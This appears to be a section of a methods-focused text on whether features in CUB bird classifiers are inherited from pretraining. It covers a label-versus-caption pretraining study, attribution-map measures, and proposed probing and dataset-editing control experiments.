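Ideally, an experiment on inherited features would hold the final training constant and vary only the training before it. Kibria and Lafond (2026) did this with CUB in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*. They started with two copies of a vision transformer that had ImageNet weights, then trained one on CUB's species labels and the other to produce descriptions of the same birds. To produce the descriptions, they connected the second copy to the language model GPT-2 and froze most of GPT-2's weights. They then trained both copies as species classifiers with identical settings and the same amount of computation.

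The researchers compared the finished classifiers using attribution maps, which estimate how much each of an image's 196 patches contributes to the prediction. They made the maps with two methods. One combines the attention weights from all layers, and the other also takes into account how the score for the predicted species changes with each attention weight. They evaluated the maps with five measures.

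| Measure | Better value | Better training |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence as the most important patches disappear first | Lower | Captions |
| Confidence as the least important patches disappear first | Higher | Labels, slightly |
| Share of the map that falls on the background | Lower | Captions |
| Average value near annotated body parts, divided by the average elsewhere on the bird | Higher | Captions |
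| Earth Mover's Distance between the map and the annotated body parts | Lower | Captions |

These results went in the same direction for both kinds of map and across random seeds. The main trends also appeared on Oxford Pets and with a larger transformer. Training on captions didn't improve classification accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. The results support the claim that earlier training can affect what a classifier relies on, even after identical fine-tuning.

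The cause of the difference is less certain. The captions described the birds' appearance but left out the species and the background, which may be why this network relied less on background. Each photograph also had ten captions but only one label. The other network trained on species labels in both stages, so it had more opportunity to learn to use backgrounds that happen to go with certain species. Training a third network on captions that mention the background would help separate these explanations.

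Some of the measures also depend on the network as well as the quality of the map. If one classifier relies on a few patches and another relies on many, the first will lose confidence faster even if both maps are equally accurate. A map also shows only where the important patches are, so a high value on the wing could come from its bars, colour or outline.

Both networks started from the same ImageNet weights and then trained on the same CUB photographs, but with different kinds of supervision. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would change if the starting weights came from iNaturalist.

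### A control experiment on CUB

An experimenter could test whether a feature comes from CUB or the source by fine-tuning the same architecture from iNaturalist, ImageNet and random weights, with at least five seeds for each, and by examining the two source networks before fine-tuning. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.7 points, as it was for ProtoTree, five runs from each start give a standard error of about 0.44 points for the difference in mean between two starts.

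The experimenter should pretrain several networks on each source rather than only vary the seed. If all five iNaturalist runs start from the same downloaded weights, a peculiarity of those weights will look like an effect of iNaturalist.

Using identical training settings for every source keeps the comparison simple, but those settings may suit only one source, which may explain ProtoTree's 18%. One solution is to run the experiment twice, once with identical settings and once with settings tuned separately for each source.

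Training from random weights raises another difficulty because CUB is so small. Kibria and Lafond report that their transformer did much worse and trained unstably without ImageNet weights. Such a network might lack a feature simply because it performs poorly. The experimenter could limit the comparison to photographs that all the networks classify correctly, or use NABirds, which has four times as many training images as CUB.

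To avoid judging features by eye, the experimenter could use CUB's annotated attributes, which include wing patterns and bill shapes. The steps for each attribute would be:

1. Train a linear probe for the attribute on photographs of 150 species, and test it on the other 50. This prevents the probe from simply recognising the species and recalling that it has wing bars.
2. Remove the probe's direction from the activations and measure how much species accuracy falls, compared with removing other directions along which the activations vary equally.
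3. Use the human annotations to check how well the attribute separates CUB's species, without any network.

The table shows how to read the main patterns. A feature matters to a network if removing it lowers accuracy more than removing a comparable direction does.

| Source networks with the feature before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned networks to which it matters | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Any or none | All three starts | CUB's photographs are enough to teach the feature |
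| iNaturalist only | iNaturalist start only | The feature is inherited, and CUB permits it without requiring it |
| Both | Both pretrained starts, but not the random one | Both sources supplied it, or CUB is too small to teach it |
| Neither | Both pretrained starts, but not the random one | The networks learned it from CUB with the help of other inherited features |
| One or both | None | It is left over from the source and plays little part in the new task |
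| Neither | Random start only | Pretraining led the other networks to use different features |
| Any or none | Some seeds from each start, but not others | CUB permits several solutions, and chance decides between them |

The strongest evidence that a feature reflects CUB is that networks from all three starts rely on it. Even then, it could reflect how people photographed the birds. If every network relied on green leaves, for example, the likely explanation would be that CUB shows some species mainly among leaves. The dark neck markings that Yang and colleagues studied may fit the pattern in which only networks with random starts rely on a feature, since pretrained networks seemed to make little use of them.

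A network may store the same information in a second direction, so the experimenter should also train a new probe after removing the first direction. If the new probe still detects wing bars, the removal was incomplete.

A more direct test is to edit CUB's training photographs so that wing bars appear equally often in every species, then repeat the fine-tuning from each set of starting weights. This estimates how often a wing-bar feature appears when wing bars don't distinguish the species, which is the denominator of the ratio at the start of this section. If the feature remained in the iNaturalist networks and still affected their predictions, finding it in an ordinary CUB network would be very weak evidence about CUB. If it disappeared or stopped affecting predictions, the original finding would be much stronger evidence.

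### Inherited features that are true of the birds

Arguably, none of this is a flaw if the inherited features are correct. Wing bars are real markings that birdwatchers use, so a network that learned them from iNaturalist has learned something true about birds. The blue feathers in the CLIP experiment are a similar case.

The objection is right for someone who only wants to identify birds. Where a useful feature came from makes no difference as long as it keeps working on new photographs. Origin also matters little to someone who wants to know how a particular classifier makes its predictions. If suppressing the wing-bar feature changes the output, the classifier uses that feature, whether it came from iNaturalist or CUB.

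But a feature that birds really have may not distinguish the species in CUB. Wing bars may fail to separate two species that both have them. In the blue jay example, the experiment shows that the classifier uses the blue feathers as a clue, but we know the clue is a good one because we can look at blue jays and nutcrackers.

If the question is about birds in nature, an inherited feature may even be better evidence than one learned from CUB, because iNaturalist 2017 has nearly 100 times as many training images and covers many more species. But the evidence then comes from iNaturalist, so the researcher should examine that dataset for errors and for the effects of its photographers' habits, which examining CUB would not reveal.

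Mistaking a feature's origin can also make the evidence for it look stronger than it is. Suppose a biologist fine-tunes the same iNaturalist network separately on CUB, NABirds and Birdsnap, and finds a feature for eye rings each time. All three networks may have inherited the feature from the iNaturalist network, so the three findings may not be independent. To get independent confirmation, the biologist could measure eye rings directly on museum specimens or train networks that share no source data.
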